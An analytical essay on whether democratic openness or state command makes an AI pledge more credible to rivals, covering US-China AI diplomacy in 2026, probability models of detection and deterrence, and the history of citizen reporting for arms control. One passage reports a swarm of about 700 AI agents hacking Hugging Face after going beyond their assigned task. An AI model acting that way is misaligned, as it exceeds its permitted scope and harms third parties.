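# Openness or Command: Which Makes a State's AI Pledge More Credible to Its Rivals?

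## What an AI pledge promises and the two reasons offered for believing it

An AI pledge is a state's promise to other states that the development or use of artificial intelligence under its jurisdiction will stay within a stated limit. A government might promise that nobody on its territory will carry out a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) that exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. It might also promise to keep AI out of some use, such as launching weapons without a human decision. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, prefers a pledge tied to warning signs. Governments would agree in advance on indicators, including unusual jumps in computing power and growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own. Developers would slow or pause specified work when those indicators moved too fast for safeguards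 to keep up.

A pledge is useful only if the other side believes it. A state that holds back while its rival presses on may lose the lead in a technology that both regard as central to their economic and military power. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, points out that both the United States and China face this problem. Washington would be foolish to slow down if Beijing did not, he argues, and Beijing would have every reason to defect if it believed that American laboratories were continuing in secret. A rival therefore applies a discount to a pledge, which is the amount by which it lowers its confidence in the pledge to allow for possible violation. A small discount may leave the rival with enough confidence to justify restraint in return, but a large one leaves it little reason to change its behavior.

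In most nuclear agreements, governments promise to limit weapons they own, but frontier AI belongs mostly to companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and its developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. Their staff decide when a training run starts and how large it will be. A government that pledges to limit the size of training runs is therefore making a promise about what companies will do. It has to turn the pledge into a law, a licence condition or an instruction, check whether the companies comply, and act against those that don't.

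### Two ways to break a pledge

Suppose a state has pledged that no training run on its soil will exceed, say, 10^28 operations. One of its companies wants to train a model that needs more than that, so its managers split the run between two data centres, record it as two unrelated experiments, and send the ministry two reports, each showing a run under the limit. The ministry suspects nothing. This is a firm-level violation, in which a company breaks the state's pledge against the government's wishes or without its knowledge.

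Suppose instead that the defence ministry orders the run. It supplies a guarded building and the electricity, and it tells the civilian regulator to certify that the company has kept to the limit. This is a state-directed violation, a breach that the government orders or knowingly shelters. The company's breach in the first story would also become state-directed if the regulator discovered the split run, decided that the model was too useful to lose and took no action.

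A firm can violate a state's AI pledge even if its managers are honest. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face. Wagman says the agents went beyond their assigned task.

The two kinds of violation can be very hard to tell apart from outside, as a dispute in September 2026 shows, although it involved no pledge. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. The agencies added that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the charge groundless. If a treaty had forbidden distillation,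 the Chinese government would have been in breach itself if it knew about the copying and ignored it, but merely weak if its own companies had deceived it.

### The argument from openness

Openness is the ability of the press, insiders, courts and legislatures to expose a violation without the government's consent. People who put more faith in democratic states point to this independence from the government. A large training run needs engineers, chips, a great deal of power and somebody to sign the contracts. Any of the people involved may become a whistleblower, an insider who deliberately reveals a violation to an authority, a rival's inspectors or the public. A reporter can publish what the insider says. A judge in an unrelated lawsuit can order a company to hand over its internal messages, and a legislative committee can call its executives to testify. A president who wanted to hide a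 forbidden programme would have to keep all of them from exposing it, and a president who expects to fail has less reason to try.

The strongest version of the argument adds that the absence of such stories gives a rival some information when reporters compete to find them, but almost none when censors would have deleted them.

Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, writes that courts, companies, researchers, journalists, civil society groups and local communities shape AI policy in the United States alongside the federal government, often at odds with one another. In China, experts may advise and citizens may complain online, within limits, but Wang finds no independent centres of pressure. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University and one of the country's few prominent critics of AI surveillance, objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019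 and later to a planned national system of online identification. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. An engineer in Shenzhen who knew of an illicit training run could expect similar treatment for speaking out.

Still, Wang is writing about public argument over AI policy, which doesn't necessarily expose secrets. A country can argue openly about chatbots and data centres while keeping a classified programme secret for years.

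### The argument from command

Command is the government's ability to learn what its companies are doing and make them stop. Its advocates begin with the problem of a leader who makes a promise in good faith but cannot keep it. A democratic leader may sign a ceiling on training runs and intend to enforce it. Then the legislature declines to pass the law, a company persuades a judge to suspend it, or the next elected leader drops the policy. By then the rival has already kept its side of an agreement that the other government lacked the power to carry out.

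A government with strong command has fewer of these gaps. It can give orders without waiting for a statute or winning a lawsuit, and company heads who know what happened to others will probably obey. Command also takes away an excuse, because when a firm breaks a limit, foreign governments will assume that the leadership allowed it. A leadership that values its word therefore has good reason to watch its firms closely.

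Wang provides the factual basis for this argument, though as a critic of the Chinese system. In Wang's account, Chinese founders understand that the state decides the largest questions about AI, including what limits it must obey. For example, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Wang quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." Wang expects Beijing to come to any AI negotiation with a more unified position than Washington, which will be under pressure from an open quarrel at home. Wang sees this discipline as the product of repression, but a foreign government that only wants to know whether Chinese firms will respect a limit may consider it an advantage.

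Chinese scholars who commented on the talks of September 2026 offered other grounds for confidence. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents does not require the two sides to trust each other first, because it rests on their shared vulnerabilities. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both discussed procedures between governments, and neither cited Beijing's control over its companies.

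### Different worries

Openness helps outsiders find a breach, while command helps a willing government prevent one. An official in Washington who fears that a Chinese laboratory will hide a large training run from its own ministry can take some comfort from Beijing's command over its firms. If the official instead fears that the Chinese leadership has ordered the run, command offers no comfort and may make matters worse, since a government that can stop its firms from training a model can also order them to train one and keep it secret. The position is roughly reversed for an official in Beijing. American openness gives some hope that a secret government programme would leak, but much less assurance that a company will keep its training runs under the ceiling, because press reports can expose a run but cannot stop it.

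The two reasons overlap somewhat. Fear of exposure prevents some breaches, courts can order companies to stop as well as to disclose, and a ministry may learn from the press what its inspectors missed. But the argument from command depends mostly on a government being willing to control its companies, and a rival can't infer that willingness from the ability to do so. Neither government's motives are reassuring. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead, and Beijing, as Lim and Kok report, has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up.

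### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, so they are the main example in any discussion of AI pledges. Neither is purely open or purely run by command. The American government classifies much of its military work and can give technology companies orders. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Wang notes that worries about scams and job losses do appear in public in China, especially in the language of responsible governance, and that people widely discussed a court ruling against a company that had dismissed a worker because AI had taken over the job. The Chinese government's command may also be incomplete. If Chinese firms did copy American models without officials knowing,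 then the ministries knew less about those firms than their reputation suggests.

The year's diplomacy began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Wang counts an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails" among the summit's few concrete results. Lim and Kok write more cautiously that the two leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Both accounts can be true if the leaders agreed to cooperate in general and left the formal arrangements for later.

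On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry treated that round of trade talks as the setting for the two countries' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. As it closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, American officials then announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence bulletin from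 China's state news agency, confirmed both. The Americans called the subject "super intelligence" and reported that both leaders had agreed to the term, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted to keep it that way, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not made public who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, and they had announced no separate date for the November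 exchange (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Bessent expected that exchange to cover checks on advanced systems before their release, which would come closer to a real limit on companies, but China's public summary did not list the topic.

Outsiders can check whether delegations meet, but they can hardly check whether governments report incidents through the channel. With no agreed threshold for reporting, a government that keeps an incident to itself has broken no commitment. Even with a threshold, the other side could complain of silence only after learning of the incident some other way. Earlier hotlines do not inspire much confidence either. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get their Chinese counterparts on the line. Manoj Harjani, who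 studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told them that the alert system would do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

The third step came from Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Of the year's results, it is the closest to an AI pledge because it concerns a limit on use, but it is also the vaguest and rests on one man's description. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might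 not. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no reference to military use.

Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent did not mention verification, meaning organised checks by other parties that a state is keeping its pledge. It is hard to see what inspectors would look for, because a missile follows the same path whether an officer or software chose to launch it. The armed forces are also the ones who must carry out this pledge, so there is little danger of a technology company breaking it without its government's knowledge. Beijing's control over its AI firms therefore gives Washington almost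 no reason to believe the pledge.

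## How a rival can put numbers on its doubt

Before it settles on a discount, a rival has to weigh its fear of a cheating government against its fear of a disobedient company. A small probability model makes the comparison easier to follow. The model and all its numbers are illustrations made for this text, and they do not measure any real country. Take a pledge that has to hold for one year, and five quantities:

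- *s* is the chance that the government orders or shelters a violation.
- *f* is the chance that a company tries to break the limit although the government is honest.
- *c* is the share of such attempts that the government stops.
- *d_s* is the chance that the rival learns of a state-directed violation in time.
- *d_f* is the chance that it learns of a firm-level violation in time.

The chance that a violation takes place and the rival does not learn of it in time is then:

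s(1 − d_s) + (1 − s) × f × (1 − c) × (1 − d_f)

The first term covers a government that cheats and goes unnoticed. The second covers an honest government where a company tries to cheat, the ministry misses it, and the rival doesn't find out until too late. Openness raises *d_s* and *d_f*, while command raises *c*.

Analysts have done sums like this since the 1960s, when disarmament problems gave rise to a branch of game theory about inspectors and the parties they inspect, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection games* (2002). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses nearly the same product for states that try to build a bomb in secret: the rate of attempts times one minus the chance of detection, added up over ten years. The inputs are the least reliable part of these calculations. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a network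 of linked probabilities for inspectors who want to know whether their host is cheating, and concedes that some of the probabilities are "somewhat arbitrarily selected". The inputs below are even more arbitrary, and are useful mainly for finding out which of them the answer depends on.

Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, called verification effective if his side could detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" (recalled in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). By that definition, a newspaper story that appears after the rival has lost its lead counts as a failure to detect. A government that plans to cheat will pick the route on which it is least likely to get caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that a set of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part, so *d_s*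 should describe the best hiding place available, not the average one.

### An open state and a commanding state

Suppose two governments, one open and one commanding, are equally likely to cheat, and their companies are equally likely to try. The open state is better at exposing violations, while the commanding state is better at stopping its companies from cheating.

| | Open state | Commanding state |
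|---|---|---|
| Government cheats (*s*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A company tries to (*f*) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of company attempts the government stops (*c*) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Rival learns of a state-directed violation (*d_s*) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rival learns of a firm-level violation (*d_f*) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Chance of an undetected violation** | **8.9%** | **9.9%** |
| **Chance of any violation, detected or not** | **26.2%** | **12.7%** |

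In the open state, the government's own cheating contributes 0.10 × 0.40, or 4.0 percentage points. Companies add 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.30, or nearly 4.9 points, for a total of 8.9 per cent. In the commanding state, the government contributes 8.0 points and companies only 1.9. A rival that discounted each pledge by these totals would treat the first as about 91 per cent reliable and the second as about 90. That gap means nothing, because the inputs are invented. The make-up of the totals is more informative, since the government accounts for four-fifths of the doubt about the commanding state but less than half of the doubt about the open one.

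Which pledge is safer depends on *s*, the chance that the government cheats. The two are equally safe when 0.4s + 0.054(1 − s) = 0.8s + 0.021(1 − s), which gives s = 0.033/0.433, or about 7.6 per cent. The commanding state's pledge is safer below that value, and the open state's is safer above it. At 5 per cent, for example, the chance of an undetected violation is 6.0 per cent for the commanding state and 7.1 per cent for the open one. At 20 per cent, it is 17.7 per cent for the commanding state and 12.3 per cent for the open one. Two analysts who agree about everything else could therefore rank the pledges in opposite order because one puts *s* at 5 per cent and the other at 10, and neither could prove their estimate correct.

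### Warnings that come too late

The last row of the table counts every breach, detected or not, using s + (1 − s) × f × (1 − c). If both states have the same *s*, and it is below 1, the commanding state has the lower chance of a breach because its officials stop nine in ten company attempts, compared with four in ten in the open state.

Whether a rival should count all violations or only undetected ones depends on what it could do with a warning. One of the Foreign Service Journal's (2009) tests of whether a treaty is verifiable is whether remedies could reverse the damage of a violation in time. If a pledge forbids an experiment that could run out of control, or a model that anyone could copy once its file had leaked, even prompt exposure would come too late. The rival then wants the state with the fewest violations, so command matters more. When a violation brings only a slow gain in capability,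 a rival that hears of it early can resume its own work. Undetected violations are then the main danger, so openness matters more.

But the warning has to come quickly, and the time available may shrink the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both agree to pause. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

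A shorter window changes the illustration a good deal. Suppose the detection chances in the table refer to 12 months and reports arrive at a steady rate. If the window is only 5.7 months, the open state's *d_s* drops from 0.60 to 0.35 and its *d_f* from 0.70 to 0.44. The commanding state's chances drop by less, to 0.10 and 0.16, because they started lower. The chance of a violation that the rival misses is now 15.6 per cent in the open state and 11.3 per cent in the commanding one, and the crossover moves from 7.6 per cent to about 23 per cent. If an open country's scandals take two years to become public, its openness gives a rival little protection in a race that somebody could win in six months.

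### What silence proves

Suppose the year ends and the rival has heard nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the amount by which its suspicion should fall. If *p* was the suspicion beforehand and *d* the chance that a violation would have come to light, the suspicion after a silent year is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A rival might begin with a 20 per cent suspicion that a state is secretly breaking its pledge. If a violation has a 0.6 chance of being discovered within a year, a year of silence lowers that suspicion to 0.08/0.88, or 9.1 per cent. If the chance is 0.2, the suspicion falls only to 0.16/0.96, or 16.7 per cent. A second silent year would lower the figures to 3.8 and 13.8 per cent if a continuing violation were just as likely to be discovered that year. Discovery is probably less likely by then, because people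 who have kept a secret for one year have shown that they can keep it.

A commanding government can't easily make up the difference by opening its files. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show inspectors a declared facility or team, but will find it very hard to show that no undeclared team exists. It may publish its laws and even its enforcement actions and still find it very hard to prove that it hasn't secretly acted to override them.

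A year in which no violation surfaces also reduces the rival's doubt more for the open state than for the commanding one. Applying Bayes' rule to the table's totals, such a year lowers the rival's estimate of the probability of a violation of some kind from 26.2 to 10.7 per cent for the open state, and from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent for the commanding one. The open state's figure falls further because breaches by its companies would probably have surfaced.

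### Reports that are wrong

All of this assumes that every report is true. But an engineer may misread what a colleague is doing, a leaked memo may be a forgery, and an intelligence agency may claim more than it knows. In the September 2026 dispute over distillation, outsiders had little way to judge whether the American charge was true.

In this example, *a* is the chance that a convincing but false report reaches the rival during a year in which the state kept its pledge. A country with a competitive press and many lawsuits will probably produce more false reports, so *a* is set at 0.20 in the open state and 0.05 in the commanding one. With the same starting suspicion of 20 per cent, and detection at 0.6 and 0.2 as before, a report raises suspicion to 43 per cent in the open state and 50 per cent in the commanding one. A year without a report lowers it to 11.1 and 17.4 per cent. A rare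 leak from a closed system may thus deserve more alarm than a story from a system where false reports are common. If false reports were as likely as true ones, a rival would learn nothing from either a report or its absence.

The rival can insist on stronger proof before it reacts, but it will then miss more real violations. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) gives an example from a proposal to check ships' reactors with particle detectors. The inspectors must keep false alarms below 5 per cent. Knowing this, the inspected country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set their alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material. A government facing press reports could similarly try to put out so many false stories that foreign analysts ignore all but overwhelming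 evidence.

### Governments that expect exposure

The table gives both governments the same *s*, which is convenient but probably wrong. Avenhaus (2004) writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that an inspector's first aim is to deter illegal activity, and that detection matters for its own sake only when deterrence has failed. A government may never break its pledge if it expects the press to find out.

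Parshall (2026) applies a rule from the theory of inspection in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of how to find hidden AI chips through the electricity they use. A rational actor cheats only if its chance of getting caught is smaller than gain/(gain + penalty), where the gain is what it wins by cheating undetected. For the open government, with *d_s* at 0.6, a penalty two-thirds as large as the gain is enough to deter cheating. For the commanding government, with *d_s* at 0.2, the penalty has to be four times the gain. If gain and penalty are equal, the open government complies and the commanding government cheats. The rule also explains why Parshall regards the detection target as largely a political decision. A government that expected a forbidden model to bring it a gain nine times the penalty would cheat unless its chance of getting caught was at least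 90 per cent.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government may be penalised even when it complies. If the open government faces a 20 per cent chance of this, the penalty needed for deterrence rises from two-thirds of the gain from cheating to all of it.

Gan's model has a lower threshold. Each country gets 2.5 from an agreement that both sides keep, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from the renewed race if the other side detects the advance in time. (The units are arbitrary, and Gan presents the values as illustrative.) Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. This threshold also lies between the commanding state's 0.2 and the open state's 0.6. But deterrence at this threshold gives limited protection, because a country that cheated anyway, out of miscalculation or because it valued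 the advance more than its rival supposed, would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To hold that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the two sides would need about six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and in Gan's example neither would gain enough from the agreement to justify it.

If fear of exposure halves the open government's *s* to 5 per cent and leaves the commanding government's at 10, the chance of an undetected violation becomes 7.1 per cent in the open state and 9.9 per cent in the commanding one. But the chance of any violation, detected or not, is still lower in the commanding state, at 12.7 per cent against 22.1. Even if the open government never cheated, there would be an 18 per cent chance of a breach by one of its companies, and the commanding state would do worse than that only if its government's chance of cheating exceeded about 15 per cent.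 Deterrence can make the open state's pledge more credible to a rival that has time to react, but it does much less for a rival that cannot tolerate a single breach.

A company that expects its ministry to stop nine attempts in ten has less reason to try than one that expects it to stop four in ten, so *f* may well be lower under command. If it were 0.10 there instead of 0.30, the commanding state's chance of an undetected violation would fall from 9.9 to 8.6 per cent. The improvement is small because companies were never the main source of doubt about that state.

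Exposure deters cheating only if it has unpleasant consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies ways of detecting forbidden AI work but leaves open what response would be enough to deter it. A cheat may also gain overall despite being caught. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and infers that the attempt would not be worth making. One reader objected that China could gain just by signing, because the agreement would slow America down whatever became of China's secret project. The objection has some force, because if a country caught cheating in Gan's game still ended up with 2.0 instead of 1.0, the chance of detection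 needed to deter it would rise from 32 to 58 per cent, and the open state's 60 per cent would barely suffice. A post by one of the group's members, *additional research for plan a*, also reports that colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

How high *d_s* is depends heavily on how many people must know about a violation and how likely each is to talk. Finding out whether democratic governments have cheated less often requires the historical record, not a payoff table.

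### What the ministry wants

The commanding state's *c* of 0.9 describes a government that is trying to enforce its pledge, and Parshall's study suggests what a determined one could do. To hide a training run of 10^26 operations by splitting it among sites with 16 chips each, a company would need about 130 sites. Each would draw as much power as 20 households and sit behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Some 235,000 American sites are large enough to host one, yet fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. The US workplace safety agency carries out about ten times as many inspections annually. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

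Parshall's conclusion also depends on trusted readings from meters and the grid. A government that checks its own companies can usually get those, but a foreign rival cannot count on them when that government is itself part of the violation. Such work can therefore raise *c* considerably without changing *d_s*.

An unwilling ministry can fail in two ways. It may not look very hard, which lowers *c*. At an *s* of 5 per cent, where the commanding state had the better pledge, it loses that lead once *c* drops below 0.84. Or the ministry may find the forbidden run and shelter it, which makes the breach state-directed. Suppose a government shelters one in three of the attempts it discovers. With the table's other numbers unchanged, the chance of an undetected violation rises from 8.9 to 10.3 per cent in the open state and from 9.9 to 16.4 per cent in the commanding one. The increase is larger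 under command because the ministry discovers more attempts, and so shelters more, while outsiders are less likely to hear of it.

The two inputs *s* and *c* are therefore not independent, since both depend on how much the leadership values the pledge. A rival that assigns the commanding state a *c* of 0.9 has already assumed much of the honesty it was trying to measure. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't give the rival a way to test that figure, because it leaves out how Washington and Beijing would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

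## How many people must keep a violation secret

A rival that cannot test a ministry's honesty may still hear from the people who would have to carry out a violation. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, traces this idea to 1946, when the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that citizens could help monitor nuclear agreements. Lewis Bohn took up the idea in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) turned it into a detailed plan.

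Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, had asked specialists how well inspectors could police a ban on making missiles. They found large gaps. Much rocket fuel came from common chemicals, for example, and a good radio shop stocked the parts for an airborne computer. But making missiles required many workers. Melman reckoned that devastating a large country would take 200 to 400 big missiles, that making them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour, and that a single defector could give the project away. He therefore proposed "inspection by the people", in which the treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate that would protect informants and help them move abroad.

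Others proposed adding threats and rewards. Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectorate. Szilard suggested paying informants a million dollars, tax-free, at the expense of the accused government. Even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a questioner in 1960 that he would sign such a proposal "at any time", as Portnoy recalls in *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), but nobody held him to it. Bansak (2012) attributes the loss of interest later in the decade to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which gave verification experts something new to work on.

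The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the plan after the Cold War and named it societal verification, meaning that citizens and professionals, rather than instruments and inspectors, monitor a treaty by reporting violations. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that checks which catch 90 to 95 per cent of violations are good enough for most weapons, but not for a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a few hidden bombs would let one government blackmail the rest. He wanted national laws to make reporting a right and a duty, and scientists to watch one another for suspicious changes of job or a sudden end to publications. When the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was negotiated in 2017, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" to this effect, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

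### Who would report

Portnoy named four conditions for such a scheme to work. Enough people must be willing to report. They need a safe channel to the authority that receives the reports. They must learn of the violation and recognise it as one. The authority must be able to tell true reports from false ones.

The sociologist William Evan tried to measure the first of these for Melman's book. In March 1958, Gallup's American institute, its foreign affiliates and a Japanese newspaper interviewed 3,629 people in six democracies. The interviewers asked people whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would inspect every country for nuclear weapons and missiles, whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make these weapons, and whether they themselves would report someone in their own country.

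| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

At least half the people in every country surveyed said they would report a violation. Some of the samples were skewed (43 per cent of the Japanese respondents were college graduates), and people risk nothing by telling a pollster they would report. Melman answered that half as many willing people would still be plenty. That argument is reasonable if thousands of people share the secret, but weaker if only a few dozen do.

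The wording is a bigger problem. Portnoy noticed that the last question concerned "someone" who was secretly making weapons, and wondered how many people took that to include their own government. If most of them pictured a criminal gang or a rogue company, a rival can learn more from the poll about violations by firms than about violations directed by the state. The American answers suggest that they did picture private violators. Americans were keener to report a violator than to set up the inspectorate, and those who gave reasons often said that a citizen must obey the law. Such a person might well stay silent if the government had ordered the work and the law made it secret.

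Scientists and engineers matter most because they are the most likely to understand what they see. In the poll, 84 per cent of them said they would report a violation, against 69 per cent of other respondents, and Rotblat concluded that they were the key group. But the poll included only 51 of them, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 74 to 94 per cent. The comparison also pools the six countries, so if most of the 51 were Americans, they hardly differed from other Americans.

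The poll covered no communist country, because Evan had no access to people there. Melman thought a Soviet poll would have been hard to interpret anyway, because people could not criticise the government without fear. Melman also thought inspectors in such countries might have to do almost all the work themselves. Portnoy was more hopeful, saw no reason to think Soviet scientists were less willing to inform than Western ones, and cited an argument that an autocracy would produce more informants than a democracy, but nobody had evidence either way.

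An open political system also does not guarantee that citizens will be willing to help check treaties. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim debate whether citizens of developing countries would do so. Rajagopalan warns that people who helped in India, a democracy, might look unpatriotic, and that many people in developing countries see arms control as a tool of Western domination.

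Melman's own book contains the best counterexample to its plan. Under British rule in Palestine, the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, ran a network of secret arms workshops, some with more than a hundred workers. The British, who were experienced and well equipped, searched roads, ports and airports, and went house to house under curfew. Yet they found no more than about one per cent of the arms the underground made or smuggled in. One workshop was inside a tannery that smelled so bad officers would not enter. The underground's leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven British agent in their ranks.

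The Haganah kept its arms production secret without censors or a secret police, because the people who knew about it believed they needed the weapons. Melman thought that public support on the scale found in the 1958 poll could have thwarted that production, but the people polled were not asked about weapons they thought their own survival depended on. Melman recognised that a government can also keep a secret through terror, even when its people resent what it is doing. A closed state can use both loyalty and terror, whereas an open state has to rely mainly on loyalty. If American engineers came to believe that China was cheating on an AI pledge, many of them might think it their duty to keep quiet about an American violation.

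### Sending a report and having it believed

Melman suggested the post as a safe channel for informants. The inspectorate would keep mailing itself test letters from all over the country, and if any went missing or showed signs of tampering, it would know something was wrong. Portnoy liked the idea because it intruded less on governments than the alternatives, which included a radio transmitter in every household and offices where an informant could walk in with a whole family and receive asylum.

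Test letters can show that the post works, but not that an engineer would dare to use it. In an open state, the engineer can also go to a newspaper or a member of the legislature, although Portnoy points out that the United States, like the Soviet Union, had severe penalties for revealing national security information. In a closed state, the police may watch the engineer for reasons unrelated to the letter. Portnoy doubted that an outside body could deliver a reward to an informant in such a state, or protect the informant's right to leave, against a hostile government's wishes.

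People also have to know that they are taking part in a violation. Managers in any country can divide work so that nobody sees the whole. The Manhattan Project did this on a huge scale, and Melman noted that ordinary American factories did it too. Portnoy thought the problem was worse in the Soviet Union, where even high officials knew only part of what was going on, and suggested advertisements in technical journals to explain what a violation would look like. A limit on AI training would face the same problem, because an engineer working on one half of a split training run may see only a legal experiment. Rotblat's idea of watching for scientists who stop publishing would help little, because AI companies keep much of their legal research secret.

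Portnoy's model for checking reports was the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications by 1970. It rejected about 95 per cent without asking the accused government to comment, and only about 18 cases reached a higher body. For arms control, Portnoy wanted each side to compare reports about the other with its own intelligence, then ask for an explanation, and demand an inspection only if doubts remained. The comparison is easier when the accused state is open, because analysts can also check a report against company accounts, court papers and news stories. When the state is closed, its rival may have little to check the report against and so reach a dispute over inspection sooner. Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports to guard against hoaxes, but that would exclude informants too frightened to give their names, on whom a closed state's rival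 most depends.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Melman took it for granted that a secret shared by thousands would leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon, in order to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. Suppose that *N* people share a secret and that each has a chance *p* of giving it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance *L* that the secret is out after *t* years is then:

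L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks the secret in a given year. The formula uses this chance as the yearly rate of leaks and assumes that any leak ends the secret.

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three American secrets that were exposed, and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM, a National Security Agency internet surveillance programme, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. If 30,000 people knew about it, the rate is 4.09 in a million per person per year. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years, and a headcount of 6,700 gives 4.20 in a million. The third secret, that the FBI's forensic laboratory relied on unsound methods, lasted six years among 500 people. That gives 2.45 in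 ten thousand, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

These rates depend heavily on who counts as an insider. The figure of 30,000 is the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to make secrets look easier to keep than they are. If only the 28 FBI hair analysts central to the scandal counted, the rate would be about 4.4 in a thousand. If the secret instead began when the laboratory opened in 1932, 500 insiders would give a rate of 2 in 100,000. These two estimates for the same scandal differ by a factor of about 200.

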